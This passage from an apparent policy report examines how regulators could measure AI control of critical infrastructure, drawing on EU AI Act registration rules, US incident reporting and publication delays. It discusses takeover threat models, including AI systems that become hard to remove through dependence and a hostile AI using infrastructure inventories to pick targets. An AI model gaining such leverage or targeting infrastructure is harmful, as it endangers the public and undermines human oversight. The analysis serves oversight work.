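The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also narrowed the definition of a safety component. It excludes AI used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as automation or better performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An AI that moves pumping to cheaper hours would therefore stay off the register if the worst likely result of a failure was a higher electricity bill, but would belong on it if a failure could leave a hospital without water. The company that supplies the AI makes the initial decision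 about whether the exclusion applies.

This definition makes sense for preventing accidents, but it could miss systems that matter for a takeover. If an AI that schedules pumps failed, it might pose little danger because simple controls would run the pumps instead. It could still become hard to remove if the company came to depend on it. A recital in the original Act also excludes components used solely for cyber-security. That would probably leave out a defensive agent like Le and Stadler's, even though it can restart controllers.

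Some minor systems may be easier for the public to find than major ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that a supplier who concludes that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk must still register it, though with less information. Article 49 requires these exempted systems to be registered in the EU database, with no exception for infrastructure. Under a literal reading, a waterworks' minor AI tool would be listed in the public database and its most important one in a national register.

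Factories mostly fall outside both the EU AI Act's registration requirement and its full high-risk rules. Manufacturing isn't on the list of uses that suppliers must register. The 2026 amendments moved AI in machinery from the full high-risk rules to rules specific to machinery, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the changes.

#### American law and incident reports

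Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 applies when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. The deployer must write a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The law doesn't require deployers to declare how much equipment the AI controls, so at best it encourages good practice without producing data for the indicator.

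Incident reports could show what AI control has led to. The AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But staff reversed the Ukrainian power cuts within hours and the loss of heating in Lviv within two days, so similar events caused by an AI might not count as serious incidents unless they also seriously harmed people or property.

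In the United States, a 2022 federal law directs CISA to make infrastructure companies report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. If an AI misused equipment it had permission to run, that might not be a cyber incident in the usual sense. Electricity companies separately report large disturbances to the Department of Energy, such as an uncontrolled loss of 300 MW of demand for 15 minutes. Those reports cover physical effects whatever their cause, but they aren't designed to identify which software was in control.

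| Record | What it could show | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU national registers | Safety-related AI in energy, water and road traffic | National authorities; the Act promises the public nothing |
| EU serious-incident reports | Severe failures of high-risk AI | National authorities, for infrastructure |
| Montana's risk policies | How a company manages its AI | The company, unless it chooses to share them |
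| US cyber incident reports | Intrusions and their effects | CISA and other agencies; the law exempts them from public-records requests |
| US electricity disturbance reports | Size and length of power losses | The government, with summaries for the public |
| Public MCP tools | What agents could act on | Anyone |
| AI companies' usage data | What agents did through one company's models | The company, which chooses what to publish |

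None of these records contains all the facts needed to compare Alder and Birch. A regulator could collect them by asking each large utility how many people it serves, what its AI systems may do without approval, which vendor and model they depend on, how long staff have shown they can run operations by hand, and how long a replacement would take. The nine agencies already advise owners to list their AI components, so companies that follow this guidance would have some of the answers.

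### Secrecy, safety and delay

An inventory of the infrastructure that AI systems can control could help attackers. For example, a list of towns that depend on one supplier and can't run their waterworks by hand would help both people and a hostile AI choose targets. It is therefore reasonable for the EU to keep infrastructure out of its public database. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. They can't check the simulations that SolarPower Europe withheld, for instance.

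Regulators could keep the records of individual sites private and publish the definitions they use, regional totals and yearly changes. Independent auditors could check the totals against the private records. Regulators would need to combine small regions, because if a region had only one utility, its total would reveal that utility's figures. They should also avoid storing every site's details in one place, where a single theft would expose them all.

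Another objection is that AI control can make infrastructure safer. AI can react faster than people and hold a process steadier, as the system at Yokkaichi seems to have done. A government that treated every increase in AI control as a danger might discourage improvements that save lives. The indicator should therefore not serve as a safety score. An AI system that reduces accidents can easily gain leverage too, because people come to depend on a system that rarely fails. An owner can limit this dependence and keep much of the benefit by maintaining a tested fallback, and a good indicator would be lower where one exists.

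The data may also arrive too late. Suppose unattended AI capacity doubles every year, the figures come out a year late, and a government needs two years to act on them. Capacity will grow eightfold between the measurement and the response, so the government has to start acting when the measured capacity is an eighth of the dangerous level. Publishing within three months would raise that threshold to about a fifth. Requiring companies to give notice before they hand control to an AI would raise it to a quarter, and most of the remaining delay would be the government's own. Nobody knows the dangerous level, and capacity could grow much faster than this, since one update could put an AI in charge of millions of inverters. These are reasons to give a lot of weight to common control points, which are visible before any AI uses them.

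*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes an AI's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. It argues that people can limit the power of AI systems even as the systems become more capable. By this reasoning, governments should focus on restricting what AI may control, and measuring that control in detail might seem a distraction.

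Their distinction is a good reason to measure physical control as well as test performance, because control is a large part of what they mean by power. Measurement can't replace limits, because an accurate count of the pumps an AI runs doesn't stop it from running more. But many limits can't be enforced without measurement. For example, a government couldn't cap the share of a region's electricity generation that any one supplier's AI controls without knowing which supplier's AI runs which power stations.
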